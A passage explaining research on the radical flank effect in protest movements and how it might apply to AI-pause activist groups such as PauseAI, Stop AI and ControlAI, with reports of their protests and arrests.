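Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested the effect in 2022 in two experiments with 2,772 participants, who read about invented groups in the animal rights and climate movements. Support for a moderate group rose when a second group used radical tactics such as blocking traffic, but not when the second group only had more radical aims. In 2020, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff had found in six experiments with 3,399 participants that extreme protests reduced support for the movements that used them. The two results are compatible, since a radical group can lose support while a moderate one gains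 it by comparison.

A British study found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway around London for a week in November 2022. Support for the moderate group Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive. The study had no comparison group of people who missed the news, so other events that week may have contributed.

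These findings apply only loosely to AI. The British public already knew Friends of the Earth and could tell it apart from the people blocking motorways. PauseAI and Stop AI have similar names, and many people have heard of neither, so a blockade by one could easily damage the other. PauseAI also asks for a worldwide halt, which may not sound moderate even beside a permanent ban. A group such as ControlAI, which briefs legislators, would probably gain more from the comparison.

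Civil disobedience also depends on public attention. Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet to attend Stop AI's press conference at the start of the trial. Kaufmyn's jail sentence attracted much more attention, in Israel as well as the United States. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that police removed 13 students after a two-hour occupation in Washington in August 2026. Stop AI has begun to demonstrate outside San Francisco's City Hall because, Kaufmyn said, legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies".
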